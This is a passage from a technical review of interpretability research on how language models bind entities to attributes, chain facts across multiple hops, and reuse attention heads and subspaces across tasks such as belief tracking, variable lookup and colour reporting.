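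The results for PUT and swaps support the idea that models reuse binding IDs when facts change. A PUT gives the new object a code in the subspace that the description already uses, and a swap redirects the question to an existing ID. Removal is the exception because its tag acts on the object's name and depends little on order. A model can therefore use a general lookup for static and changing texts but still rely on a shortcut for removal.

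A model can therefore make an error after a removal even when its lookup worked. If it omits the pill when listing the contents of Box 3, it may have found the right box and the right pill, then suppressed the word because of a removal elsewhere. It is not yet known whether PUT and swap use the same heads to follow an ID to its object, because the two papers traced these operations in different models.

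## Chained lookups in multi-hop reasoning

To follow two swaps, a model has to apply the second swap to the result of the first. Multi-hop questions similarly require it to use each fact to find the next. Binding IDs can help only with the steps that the text supplies, so it matters where each fact comes from.

| Source of the facts | Example | Steps that could use a binding ID |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The key is in the red box. The red box is in the kitchen. Which room is the key in? | Both |
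| Weights only | In what year was the director of *Jaws* born? | Neither |
| Text, then weights | Alice lives in the capital city of France. Which city does Alice live in? | The first |

The question about *Jaws* doesn't mention Steven Spielberg, so the prompt has no token for him that could share an ID with "Jaws". In the example with the key, each fact connects two things that the text mentions, so IDs could support both lookups, though a model might still do them another way.

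Researchers don't always distinguish between a model reading facts from the prompt and recalling them from training. *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) criticises two widely used datasets, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, because they supply paragraphs that contain the facts, so a model can answer either way.

*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) separately tested how well models chain facts stated in the prompt and facts recalled from their weights. It used chains of one to six facts from Wikidata, such as from a film to its director to the director's year of birth, and had models answer without writing out any reasoning. In the prompt condition, the prompt stated the facts under invented names, along with 16 other chains that used the same relations. The recall condition used only chains whose individual facts the model knew. Three open models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, answered every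 two-hop question correctly from the prompt, but only 37% to 64% of them from memory. With six hops, accuracy was 4% to 29% from the prompt and 2% to 6% from memory.

A third condition put the facts in the prompt under their real names, so the models could use both sources. This raised six-hop accuracy to between 36% and 71%. The condition didn't test chains that take one fact from each source, because the prompt still contained every fact.

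Two hops can be hard even when all the facts are in the prompt. When the prompt listed the links of a random network, the same three models could almost always name a neighbour of a given point, but they named a point exactly two links away only 9% to 40% of the time. This task is harder than following a single chain because each point has about three neighbours and the model must rule out closer points. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports failures on much simpler prompts. These give three people's birth years, then three statements that someone was born in the same year as someone else, then a question. Among models pretrained on up to a trillion tokens, only transformers with 8 billion parameters reached about 50%, against 33% for guessing. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of that advantage.

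### A changed binding that feeds later steps

Feng and Steinhardt tested whether a binding can feed a longer chain, using a task they call ONEHOP. The passage says that Elizabeth lives in the capital city of France and Ryan lives in the capital city of Scotland. The question adds that the person living in Vienna likes rose, the one in Edinburgh likes rust, the one in Tokyo likes orange and the one in Paris likes tan. It then asks what colour Elizabeth likes. To reach "tan", the model needs three links:

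1. Elizabeth to France, which the passage states.
2. France to Paris, which the model knows from training.
3. Paris to tan, which the question states.

Feng and Steinhardt used LLaMA-65b instead of LLaMA-30b because this task is harder than their other tasks. They applied the same mean interventions as in the CAPITALS task.

| Question about | No edit | Countries' IDs swapped | People's IDs swapped | Both swapped |
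|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| Second person | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.77 |

Feng and Steinhardt's accuracy measure compares only the answers that belong to the two people, so guessing would give 0.50, even with four colours in the task. A score of 0.25 after a swap on one side means that the other person's colour scored higher about three quarters of the time. The right colour had scored higher roughly as often before the swap, so the reversal is as complete as the model's ability on this task allows.

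The experiment shows that later inference uses the changed binding. After one swap, the model mostly answers as if Elizabeth lived in Edinburgh, so it starts from the new country both when it recalls the capital and when it searches for a colour. This is stronger evidence than an edit that changes only which word the model copies would provide.

The experiment does not show that the last link uses binding IDs, because the researchers never edited the IDs of the cities or the colours. The model could find "tan" by matching the word "Paris", much as an induction head would. It might also take the steps in a different order from the one listed. When it reads "Paris" in the question, it could look back to "France" and connect the city with Elizabeth before it reaches the question about her. Swapping only the binding vectors of "Paris" and "Edinburgh" would test the last link more directly.

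### Two lookups after the question

Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, studied chains whose facts are all in the prompt. In a typical prompt, they used invented names to state that a species belongs to a genus and that the genus belongs to a family, then asked for the species' family. When they added one unrelated chain of the same kind, Llama 2 7B's probability for the right answer fell by about half. The model gave similar probabilities to the two families, so it had apparently identified that the answer was a family but not which one.

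Guo and colleagues studied how a transformer could learn to ignore such distractors by training a small one with three layers and one attention head per layer. Each prompt contained five chains in random order. Each chain had a *source* A, a *bridge* B and an *end* C, with the fact A→B somewhere before the fact B→C. The prompt finished with one of the sources, and the model had to give the matching end.

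For about the first 400 training steps, the model learned only to guess among the five ends. Its first layer copied the first entity of every fact to the position of the second. Its second layer gathered, at each second entity, all the first entities that had appeared before it. The last token then attended equally to all the second entities. A bridge is the second entity in one fact and the first entity in another, and these two appearances had opposite effects on its score that cancelled out, leaving only the ends. The model could identify the right kind of answer without following any chain.

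At around 800 steps, accuracy rose abruptly to 100%. The model now used what Guo and colleagues call a *sequential query*:

1. In the first layer, B receives a copy of A, and C receives a copy of B.
2. In the second layer, the A at the end of the prompt matches the copy of A stored at B and brings back B.
3. In the third layer, B matches the copy of B stored at C and brings back C.

The payload of the first lookup becomes the pointer for the next, as in the two-stage lookback in belief stories. Here, however, the addresses are copies of the entities, not order codes, which makes them a lexical signal in the terminology of *Mixing Mechanisms*.

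Guo and colleagues explain the sudden improvement with a model that has just three parameters, one for the strength of each step. If $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ are the attention weights on the right tokens in the three layers and $N$ is the length of the sequence, then

$$w_1=S(\alpha,N),\qquad w_2=S(\beta w_1,2N),\qquad w_3=S(\gamma w_1w_2,2N),\qquad S(u,M)=\frac{e^u}{e^u+M}$$

Here $S(u,M)$ is the weight on a token with score $u$ when $M$ other tokens score zero. Because the later weights depend on the earlier ones, strengthening one step barely improves the answer until the other steps work too. In simulation, the error hardly changed for about 1,000 steps, then dropped as all three parameters rose together. This reduced model cannot guess among the ends, and it lacks the full transformer's slow early improvement. That supports the claim that guessing produced the early improvement and the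 sequential query produced the jump.

The small transformer did not learn the most efficient method. In theory, each end could first fetch its own source through the bridge, leaving the last token only one lookup. For longer chains, the number of layers this method needs would grow logarithmically with the number of hops, while the sequential query needs one layer per hop plus one.

The evidence from pretrained models concerns only their outputs, because nobody traced the attention heads involved. After Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 1,000 prompts with one distracting chain each, it gave the right answer a high probability even with four distracting chains. This result is consistent with the sequential query, which works for any number of chains, but also with the more economical method. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B coped better with extra distractors before any fine-tuning, and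 16 decoy chains did not mislead the models in *ImplicitHop*, so guessing is not a general feature of newer models.

### Variables that refer to other variables

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a larger transformer on longer chains. Their programs assign a digit or an earlier variable to each variable, as in

b = 8, q = b, z = q

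and the last line asks for the value of one of them. Finding z takes three hops, from z to q to b to 8. The actual programs had 17 lines and up to four relevant hops, with other chains as distractors, some of which branched off the right one. The model had 12 layers and 37.8 million parameters, and it trained on 450,000 programs. It went through three phases.

| Training steps | Accuracy | Main strategy |
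|---|---|---|
| 0 to 800 | about 12% | Give some digit |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | 56% | Give the digit on the first or second line |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | 99%, then over 99.9% | Follow the chain |

The middle strategy often works because long chains tend to start near the top of the program. During this phase, the model was right over 90% of the time when the answer was on the first line and about 65% of the time when it was on the second.

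To trace the final mechanism, Wu and colleagues changed the digit at the start of a chain and copied activations from the changed program into the original. They found that the digit moves along the right-hand sides of the assignments. If the digit is 8, the model fetches it at the "b" in "q = b", then fetches it from that position at the "q" in "z = q". At the end, the model matches the queried variable with the value it has already found.

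This runs in the opposite direction to the sequential query, probably because of the order of the facts. In the programs, a variable always has a value before another line refers to it, so the model can resolve each line as it reads. In Guo and colleagues' prompts, the model reads A→B before B→C, so it can't yet resolve B. Neither study varied this order, but the contrast suggests that a model may resolve the same chain of facts differently depending on which fact comes first.

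Different attention heads handle different hops, with some overlap. Two heads in layers 6 and 7 handle most of the first hop, and three in layers 7 to 9 handle most of the second and third. One of these three, in layer 8, takes part in both the second and third hops. This is a small example of reuse within a task, and it implies that the representations at the two hops are similar enough for the same head to read. In four-hop programs, the researchers could trace the digit only partway along the chain.

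The early shortcut never disappeared. When the answer was on the first line, changing the last token's activation in layer 2, long before the chain mechanism could have finished, still changed the final answer more than 80% of the time. Nearly perfect accuracy can therefore come from two mechanisms that compensate for each other's failures.

The programs also involve binding in a slightly different sense. Wu and colleagues found one subspace for the digits and another for the variable names. Swapping only the contents of the digit subspace changed the answer as predicted in 92% of cases, and swapping only those of the name subspace did so in 87%. The subspaces have 10 and 26 dimensions, matching the number of digits and letters. This suggests that the model keeps track of variables by name, as the model of Guo and colleagues does with its entities, rather than by an abstract ID, which would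 not have to represent the letter.

### Combining a lookup with addition

A model can also use the result of a lookup in another kind of operation, such as addition. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer with one head per layer to add two numbers modulo 59, where either number could be given as a variable. Given c = 1, b = 17, a = 42 and the sum b + 19, the model should answer 36.

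In the first layer, each number in the assignments picks up the name of its variable, and the final "=" token picks up the two terms of the sum. In the second layer, the "=" token uses the variable names to find the right numbers. The last MLP then does the addition. If $a$ and $b$ are the embeddings of the two numbers, and $OV_2$ is the transformation that the second attention layer applies to what it copies, the output is approximately

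$$W_U\,\mathrm{MLP}_2\big(OV_2(a)+OV_2(b)\big)$$

where $W_U$ turns the result into scores for each possible answer. On its own, this part of the model added 99.94% of all pairs of numbers correctly. Its input was also nearly identical whether the prompt gave the numbers directly or through variables. The MLP therefore needs no separate procedure for variables, because the lookup delivers them in the same form as ordinary numbers.

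This explains how the model handled combinations it had never seen. The researchers left about 30% of number pairs out of training in every form, including as values of variables, and the model got 99.4% of them right. It got 99.6% right when variables appeared in positions in the sum where they had never appeared during training. The model learned addition before variable lookup, so lookup could build on the addition it had already learned.

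Exoo and colleagues analysed the mechanism in a single training run of a very small model. Their result is still a clearer case of composition than ONEHOP, because they located the point where the lookup ends and the next operation begins. The lookup again relies on variable names, so the result doesn't show that binding IDs can play the same role.

### Chains of facts from the weights

Attention heads in many layers can read a fact from the text, because the activations that represent it are available to all of them. A fact from training is available only in the layers whose weights encode it, which makes chaining harder. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with an eight-layer transformer and invented facts. The model learned every fact individually, but only some also appeared in two-hop training questions. It eventually answered new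 two-hop questions correctly if the second fact was one of these, even when the first was not. If the second fact had appeared only individually, the model failed no matter how long it trained.

The bridge entity became clearly readable around layer 5, so the second lookup had to happen in the layers above. But when the model learned a single fact, the lower layers had already found the answer and the upper layers only had to pass it on to the output, so the upper layers never learned to look the fact up. Zhang and colleagues supported this by finding that a linear map could reproduce almost exactly what the upper layers do with single facts, but not what they do with two-hop questions. Training the upper layers to look up the same facts from internal representations substantially improved the model's answers to questions it had failed.

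Zhang and colleagues also solved the problem with a *looped* transformer, which runs the same layers twice, so that a fact learned for the first hop is available for the second. But looping isn't always enough. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested an ordinary looped transformer on bridge entities that had appeared in no two-hop training example, and it answered almost none of the questions. They built models that pass the bridge to the second loop as if it were a word in the input. Two of the three versions were almost perfect when trained only on answers. When the models were trained on every token, as language models are, accuracy rose and then declined, although the model still recalled both facts.

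*Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (Lin, Chen and Xu, 2025) had also identified the mismatch that design addresses. A model that learns "a leads to b" and "b leads to c" can represent b differently as an output than as an input. Adding training examples that map b to itself made two-hop answers possible. But the added examples also made them possible for a model with one layer and uniform attention, which can't take two steps and had instead formed a direct association from a to c. Lin and colleagues found signs of the same shortcut in fine-tuned language models, so a correct two-hop answer is weak evidence that a model performed two lookups.

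The mismatch also matters for facts that a language model learns through fine-tuning. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found that Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o could not combine two invented facts learned this way, but could combine one with a fact from ordinary training. Both facts are in the weights in this second case, unlike in ONEHOP, which combines a fact in the weights with one in the text. According to *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026), the failure occurs because fine-tuning stores a fact as an answer to give rather than as an entity that the next step can use.

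Models have become better at combining facts they learned in ordinary training. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* tested models, without letting them write out their reasoning, on questions such as who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year equal to 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of two-hop questions correctly. Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% when the prompt ended with a meaningless count from 1 to 300, which gave them more tokens to compute on. Without the count, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46%. When the prompt included tables of all the relevant facts and repeated the question, Claude Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly, which again shows how much easier chaining is when the facts are in the text.

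### The order of hops across layers

If a model recalls facts one after another, the bridge entities should appear in its activations before the answer. Several studies support this. In the models trained for *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025), shallower layers handled the earlier hops and deeper layers handled the later ones, all at the last token before the answer. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) examined individual attention heads over 100 cases. Heads that mainly restored the bridge entity tended to come before those that mainly restored the answer, although many heads contributed to both.

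Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, found that this order can reverse in longer chains. They used Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a different prompt and has the model describe its content. On two-hop questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the bridge became readable at the subject's name around layer 5 on average, and the answer at the last token around layer 10. On four-hop questions, the answer became readable at the last token around layer 4, before the first bridge became readable at the subject's name at nearly layer 6.

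A model that had to find each bridge before looking up the next fact could not produce the answer before the bridge. Liu and colleagues propose instead that the shallow layers recall many related facts at once and that deeper attention layers select from them. The early answer may act somewhat like an intuition, and it had a stronger effect in the weaker model and on longer questions. Early recall could also reflect a shortcut, since the end of a question can make some answers likely whatever the subject is. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that models process every multi-hop question as a series of lookups. Recall from weights may not need each hop to supply the pointer for the next, as the sequential query does.

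### Writing down the intermediate steps

When a model writes out its intermediate results, the bridge entity becomes part of the text, so the next hop can start again from the first layer. The model no longer has to fit the whole chain into one pass. If the chain of facts is in the prompt, the model can repeat a single lookup for each hop.

Writing out intermediate steps only helps if the model uses them. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) tested this on chains of two to six facts about invented entities, all of them in the prompt. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B had to write each intermediate entity on its own line before the answer. The researchers also ran a version of each prompt in which one fact led to a different entity. They took the activations at that written step and inserted them at the same step in the original run, leaving the text unchanged.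 If the model relied on the step, it should continue from the substituted entity and reach a particular wrong answer.

| Change, in Qwen3-4B | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Activations at the written step | 76.9% |
| Activations at another position | 11.3% |
| Activations at the fact in the prompt | 83% |
| Text of the written step | 88.2% |

The first result is good evidence that Qwen3-4B uses its written steps, since the effect was close to that of changing the fact itself. The edit worked in early and middle layers but had no effect by layer 20 of 36, so the model must read the written entity from fairly shallow activations when it generates later steps.

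Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that editing the text overstates how much a model depends on its written steps. But some of the gap of about 11 percentage points between the two edits may arise because the text edit is stronger. It changes the step at every layer, while the main activation edit replaces it only at layer 8, so earlier layers still process the original word.

Qwen3-1.7B depended less on its written steps than Qwen3-4B did. In Qwen3-1.7B, the activation edit produced the predicted answer in 68% of two-hop cases but only 30% of six-hop cases, while Qwen3-4B stayed between 75% and 79% at every length. A correct chain of written steps is therefore a less reliable guide to how the smaller model reached its answer. These results come from two small models of one family. They show that the next lookup uses the written entity as input, but because the edits replaced whole activations,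 they don't show whether the lookup uses the entity's name, its order of mention or both.

### No transfer test for multi-hop tasks

No study appears to have moved binding or ordering IDs between a multi-hop task and another task, so whether the two tasks share a code remains untested. Feng and Steinhardt left ONEHOP out of their transfer experiment, and the mean interventions within ONEHOP used ONEHOP's own vectors. *Latent Assembly* (2026) has the related aim of linking operations across tasks, but it focuses on the operations themselves and cites binding IDs and lookbacks as earlier work on how models track entities.

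A transfer test would have to check separately how the model connects the hops. In the example with the key, one ID could link the key to the red box and another the red box to the kitchen. To connect these facts, the model also has to recognise that both mention the same box. It could do this by matching the words, as the small trained models do. Alternatively, the second mention could take the same order code as the first, which is plausible because Dai and colleagues found that repeated mentions of a box don't advance the count.

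Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by copying an order code from a simple list of boxes to the second mention of the red box. If the model then followed the chain to a different room, the join between the lookups would depend on a code that the two tasks share. If only the first lookup responded to transferred codes, multi-hop reasoning would use the shared binding code for that lookup but rely on something else to continue the chain.

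## Direct tests of shared components across tasks

Besides transferring binding IDs, researchers have tested whether different tasks use the same parts of a model by comparing attention heads, switching off groups of units, and transferring other signals. Most of these studies find some sharing, but it is harder to establish which step the tasks share.

### Names and coloured objects in GPT-2

By 2022, researchers had a detailed account of how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "Robert gave a ring to" with the name of the other person. Critics often said such work explained one narrow task at a time. In 2023, Merullo and colleagues therefore looked for the same circuit in a second task, naming the colour of one of three objects. They chose this task because it seemed to need a similar strategy, so the overlap they found is not typical of two randomly chosen tasks.

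"Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models" compared the attention heads that GPT-2 Medium uses in two tasks. In indirect object identification, the model completes a sentence with the correct name, and in Colored Objects, it gives the colour of an object described earlier in the prompt. The study used path patching in three stages to find the heads that affect the answer, and kept the most important 2% of heads at each stage. It found 25 heads that mattered for both tasks, four that mattered only for names and three that mattered only for colours. The model also went through similar steps in both tasks.

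1. Early heads detect a repeated word, such as "Robert" in the name task or "pencil" in a question about a pencil's colour.
2. In the name task, *inhibition heads* use this signal to steer later heads away from "Robert". In the colour task, *content gatherer heads* instead tell the later heads which object the question is about.
3. *Mover heads* attend to a name or colour and copy it to the output.

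The fourth head that mattered only for names was a *negative mover head*, which lowers the score of whatever word it attends to.

On the colour task, GPT-2 Medium always named one of the three colours in the text, but chose the right one only about half the time. Merullo and colleagues reasoned that the inhibition heads should help with this task too if they received the right signal. They forced these heads and the negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours.

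| Heads edited | Accuracy on colours |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover head | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The gain in accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers used the right answers to decide where the heads should attend. Making the negative mover head attend to the wrong colours is nearly the same as suppressing those colours directly. The response of the mover heads is more informative because the researchers did not edit them. Once the inhibition heads attended to the wrong colours, the mover heads attended less to those colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer. Inhibition heads have the same effect on mover heads in the name task, so this connection works in both tasks.

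Counting shared heads gives different results in larger models. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the largest direct effect on each task. The two tasks had five of these heads in common in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But in GPT-2 XL, five of the top ten heads for the names task did the same kind of job in the colours task, though they weren't in its top ten. A larger model has more heads that can do a given job, so a low count doesn't rule out similar processing.

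### The shared-readout objection

Two tasks that end by copying a word from the text both need attention heads that copy. They can share those heads even if the model binds in a completely different way for each task before that point.

Merullo and colleagues also traced how GPT-2 Medium completes "The capital of France is". The prompt doesn't state the pairing, so the answer has to come from the model's weights. Of the seven attention heads that promoted the capital, four were also mover heads in the name and colour tasks. These four were the only overlap among the circuit's 16 components, most of which were MLPs. The model evidently uses these output heads even for a task that involves no binding.

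The heads may also have more to do with the answer's form than with how the model reaches it. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) gave Pythia-410M a series of 16 reports about, for example, whether an item was open or closed. The task was to determine whether more reports supported one state than the other, and the model was right 77% of the time. To find relevant heads, they used prompts that contained long strings of the symbols B and C instead of reports. They selected eight heads that carried the effect of the number of Bs on the model's preference for "yes" over "no".

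Switching off these eight heads lowered accuracy on the reports by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points for random heads from the same layers and 15.2 points for eight heads selected on the reports themselves. Li and colleagues say they cannot tell whether Pythia weighs evidence with the same heads in both tasks or whether the tasks share a way of answering yes or no.

Their other results suggest that the answer words matter a lot. One set of heads, selected with the answer words "various" and "successful", removed 77% of the effect of the counts when the words were "yes" and "no", but only 38% when they were "cat" and "dog", even though the counting was the same. Their search also began by ranking heads on how directly they push the model towards one answer word, which favours heads involved in the readout.

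Evidence for a shared binding mechanism is therefore stronger if it concerns steps before the readout or if the tasks require different kinds of answers.

### Variables in abstract patterns

Binding could also be one case of a broader routine. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) propose in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* that a model replaces words with abstract variables, works out which variable comes next, and looks up the corresponding word. They studied Llama3-70B on patterns of three tokens. In an ABA pattern the third token repeats the first, and in an ABB pattern it repeats the second. After two complete examples and the first two tokens of a third, such as "dog pen dog, cup sky cup, map ink", the model should answer "map". The model was right 95% of the time, and it could not rely on familiar associations between words because the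 actual tokens were random.

Yang and colleagues describe three groups of heads.

1. *Symbol abstraction heads*, in early layers, compare the tokens within an example. At the second "dog", they attend to the first one and copy its place in the example, "first", rather than the word.
2. *Symbolic induction heads*, in middle layers, act at the end of the prompt. They attend to the last tokens of the complete examples and predict that "first" comes next here too.
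3. *Retrieval heads*, in late layers, use "first" to find "map" and copy it.

To find the first two groups, the researchers used pairs of prompts that have the same right answer for different reasons. For example, the original might follow ABA and end with "map ink", while the counterfactual follows ABB and ends with "ink map". Both answers are "map". If a head carries the abstract variable, moving its output from the counterfactual to the original should make the model apply ABB to "map ink" and favour "ink". Like "Paris" in the Alice and Bob example, "ink" is not the right answer to either prompt.

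The score for a head is

$$s=\left(f(c^*)[y^*]-f(c^*)[y]\right)-\left(f(c)[y^*]-f(c)[y]\right)$$

where $f(c)[y]$ is the logit of answer $y$ to the original prompt $c$, $c^*$ is the same prompt with the head's output replaced, and $y^*$ is the answer that the hypothesis predicts. A positive score means that the replacement moved the model towards the predicted answer. To find the retrieval heads, the researchers used pairs that follow the same rule but exchange the last two tokens, so that a head carrying the word itself would change the answer.

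The variable "first" resembles an ordering ID, and the retrieval step resembles an answer lookback. Yang and colleagues compare this step to following a pointer in a computer program. But a binding ID records that a passage pairs two things, such as Bob and Thailand, while the variable in an ABA pattern comes from detecting that two tokens are the same. Only the retrieval step has an obvious counterpart in stories about boxes or beliefs, and the readout objection applies to that step most directly. The account could plausibly describe a general routine, but the pattern experiments don't show that entity tracking uses it. Comparing the heads would be a natural next step, since Prakash and colleagues found lookbacks in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 70B.

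### Outdated beliefs, photographs and variables

Sahin and colleagues used the same score to compare three very different tasks. They mainly studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 1,920 attention heads, and repeated some of the analysis in Gemma-2-27B-it.

In the *belief* task, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue. The owner drives it to Juniper Lane while she watches or after she has gone, and the question is where she would go to find it. In the *photograph* task, someone photographs the truck before or after it moves, and the question is where the photograph shows it. In the *code* task, the Python line `b = a.copy()` creates a separate list that keeps its old values when `a` changes, while `b = a` gives the same list a second name, so `b` changes too. In each task, the belief, the photograph or `b` either still matches the current state of the world or has *diverged* from it.

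The researchers matched the prompts in three ways.

| What differs between the two prompts | What stays the same |
|---|---|
| Whether the belief, photograph or list has diverged | The right answer |
| The right answer | Whether it has diverged |
| Both | |

In the first kind of pair, for example, Alice's belief is outdated in one prompt and correct in the other, but the answer is the same street. A head that carries only the street's name would therefore have no effect, while one that carries information about divergence should move the model towards the other street.

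Sahin and colleagues replaced the output of one head at a time at the last token and recorded the scores of all the heads as a profile for each condition. In the belief task, the main heads for divergence were in layers 29 to 35, and the main heads for the answer were in layers 36 to 46. The correlation between the two profiles was only 0.21. When both properties changed, the profile had a correlation of 0.98 with the sum of the separate profiles. The results in Gemma were similar. The model thus seems to detect divergence first and then retrieve the answer, using mostly different heads.

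The profiles were also similar across tasks.

| Tasks compared | Correlation for divergence | Correlation for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Belief and photograph | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Belief and code | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Photograph and code | 0.85 | 0.72 |

The readout objection can explain the last column. In a control task that asked only where something was, without a belief or a photograph, the answer profile correlated at 0.91 with the belief task and 0.95 with the photograph task. These heads apparently retrieve a location or colour regardless of why the question is asked.

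The divergence column is harder to explain in this way, because the right answer did not change. For the steering experiments, the researchers took the top 32 divergence heads for beliefs and removed any that also had large effects on the answer (those among the top 22 answer heads), which left 22. The transfer experiments described earlier used these heads, and the transferred directions had between 23% and 111% of the effect of a task's own directions. When the researchers gave each head a direction that belonged to another head, the effect almost disappeared. The transfer therefore depends on what particular heads encode, not just on disturbing the right layers.

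Sahin and colleagues then tested whether the divergence signal directs retrieval. At the last token, just before the main retrieval heads, they added or subtracted the average activation difference between false-belief and true-belief prompts. The retrieval heads, which had attended mainly to the correct location, then attended more to the other one. Restoring these heads' original queries undid 21% of the effect on the model's preference in false-belief stories and 58% in true-belief stories, compared with 5% and 7% for other heads. So the signal works partly by changing what the retrieval heads attend to, but much of its effect comes through other mechanisms.

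This edit changed the model's answers less than its preferences. Accuracy fell from 93% to 64% on true-belief stories, but only from 97% to 94% on false-belief stories, where adding a random direction gave about the same accuracy. The signal influences the answer, but editing along a single direction did not reliably reverse the answer.

The stories also confound divergence with order. An outdated belief always corresponds to the first location in the text and an up-to-date belief to the second, so the heads could carry an order code instead of a divergence signal. The researchers used code prompts to separate divergence from position. When they added filler to put the right answer at the same token position in both prompts, the heads kept 89% to 99% of their effect, so they don't simply encode token position.

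These controls don't completely rule out a code for order of mention, because the old value of a changed list element still appears before the new one. If the heads encode "earlier value" and "later value", the shared signal would be closer to an ordering ID than Sahin and colleagues suggest. However, the heads' outputs reflected more strongly whether the queried list was a copy than whether the queried element had changed, which favours the researchers' interpretation.

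The experiments support a partly shared signal for divergence and largely shared heads for retrieving the answer, but they don't test binding. Each story has only one relevant belief or photograph, so the model can answer without identifying whose belief is outdated. A test of binding would need stories in which, say, Alice and Bob have different beliefs about the same truck, as the researchers suggest.

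### One selector for paintings, beliefs and hypotheticals

A cup can be blue in reality, green in a painting and red in someone's belief. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier called such contexts *mental spaces* and argued that language creates them all through one basic operation. In July 2026, Steele and colleagues tested whether language models also treat them alike. They propose two components:

- The *value slot* is a subspace at the token for the value that holds "green", regardless of whether green is the cup's colour in reality or in a painting.
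- The *router* is a subspace at the token for the entity or the query that selects which context to read the colour from.

A typical prompt gives a cup one colour in reality and another in a painting, then ends with "Consider the cup." The researchers trained a subspace so that replacing its contents with those from another prompt would switch the model to the colour in the chosen context. They trained it on one kind of context, such as hypotheticals, and applied it unchanged to others, such as beliefs and memories.

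| Model | Answers switched in other contexts | Transfer index | Range over three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81–85% | 0.73 | 0.67–0.78 |
| Pythia-2.8b | 92% | 0.89 | 0.88–0.89 |
| Falcon3-3B | 79–84% | 0.71 | 0.66–0.74 |

An index of 0 means the subspace did no better than a random one of the same size, which switched 28% to 38% of answers. An index of 1 means it worked as well as in its own context. Steele and colleagues set 0.7 in advance as the threshold for evidence of a single mechanism. Qwen and Falcon only just reach this threshold on average, and both fall below it in at least one run.

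All these tests ask for a colour, so the subspace might control colour words rather than the choice of context. In Qwen, the researchers edited the vector at layer 34, after the heads in layers 31 to 33 that write much of the colour into the output, so the vector could already have contained the answer. This is less of a concern in Falcon, where they made the edit at layer 13, before the corresponding heads in layers 19 to 21.

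In another of their experiments, the prompt said that blue and green objects go to Anna, while red and brown ones go to Ben. A subspace trained on colour reports completely controlled which colour Qwen reported, but never changed who Qwen said should receive the object. A second subspace controlled the recipient. The two were less clearly separated in Falcon. A subspace can therefore transfer between contexts because it controls how the model reports colours, even if it doesn't control how the model uses them in other reasoning.

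A shared set of output heads is unlikely to explain the results. In all three models, none of the eight heads that contributed most to writing the painting's colour were among the eight that contributed most to writing the real colour.

The other finding comes from a test of whether the router carries a colour or selects a context. The researchers took the router's contents from a prompt about a painting in which a different object had a different colour. The model should name that object's colour if the router carried a colour, or the original object's colour in the painting if it selected a context. In three Qwen models, the answer switched to the original object's colour in the painting, and the other object's colour appeared in at most 13% of cases.

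Steele and colleagues' related study of beliefs gave an even clearer result. In Qwen, Mistral and OLMo-2, they could switch every answer between the believed and the real colour without producing the other prompt's colour. Removing the belief router from an otherwise normal run reduced OLMo-2's accuracy on belief questions from 96% to 0%, while removing random directions had almost no effect. This is strong evidence that the model uses a selector separate from the colour itself.

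It is weaker evidence that one selector serves every context, because these tests compared a painting or a belief with reality. When a prompt described both someone's past and present beliefs, the selector for each belief had no effect on questions about the other. Steele and colleagues conclude that a model creates a new router when a sentence combines contexts. The common part may therefore select something other than reality, which would make it similar to the divergence signal that Sahin and colleagues found.

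The router marks the context in which "coffee" is the right answer. Steele and colleagues distinguish it from a binding ID and from the lookback that Prakash and colleagues describe, in which "Carla" is part of an address that leads to "coffee". Steele and colleagues see the lookback and the router as stages of one process, in which a lookback can determine what a character believes and fill the value slot, and the router then selects between belief and reality. Their results extend the evidence for shared components to this selection step, but not to the step that pairs Carla with the coffee.

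### Switching off theory-of-mind units

The most direct link between beliefs and entity tracking comes from a much coarser experiment. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) asked whether models use the same units for theory of mind and for *pragmatics*, which includes understanding irony and implied meaning. Accuracy on the two kinds of task correlated at 0.68 across 48 models.

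They then used a method from neuroscience to find the relevant units in 20 models, where a unit is one entry in a layer's output vector. They compared each unit's activity on stories that require theory of mind with its activity on similar stories that don't, and selected at most the top 1% of units. They set these units to zero and measured the effect on other tasks. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of the least selective units.

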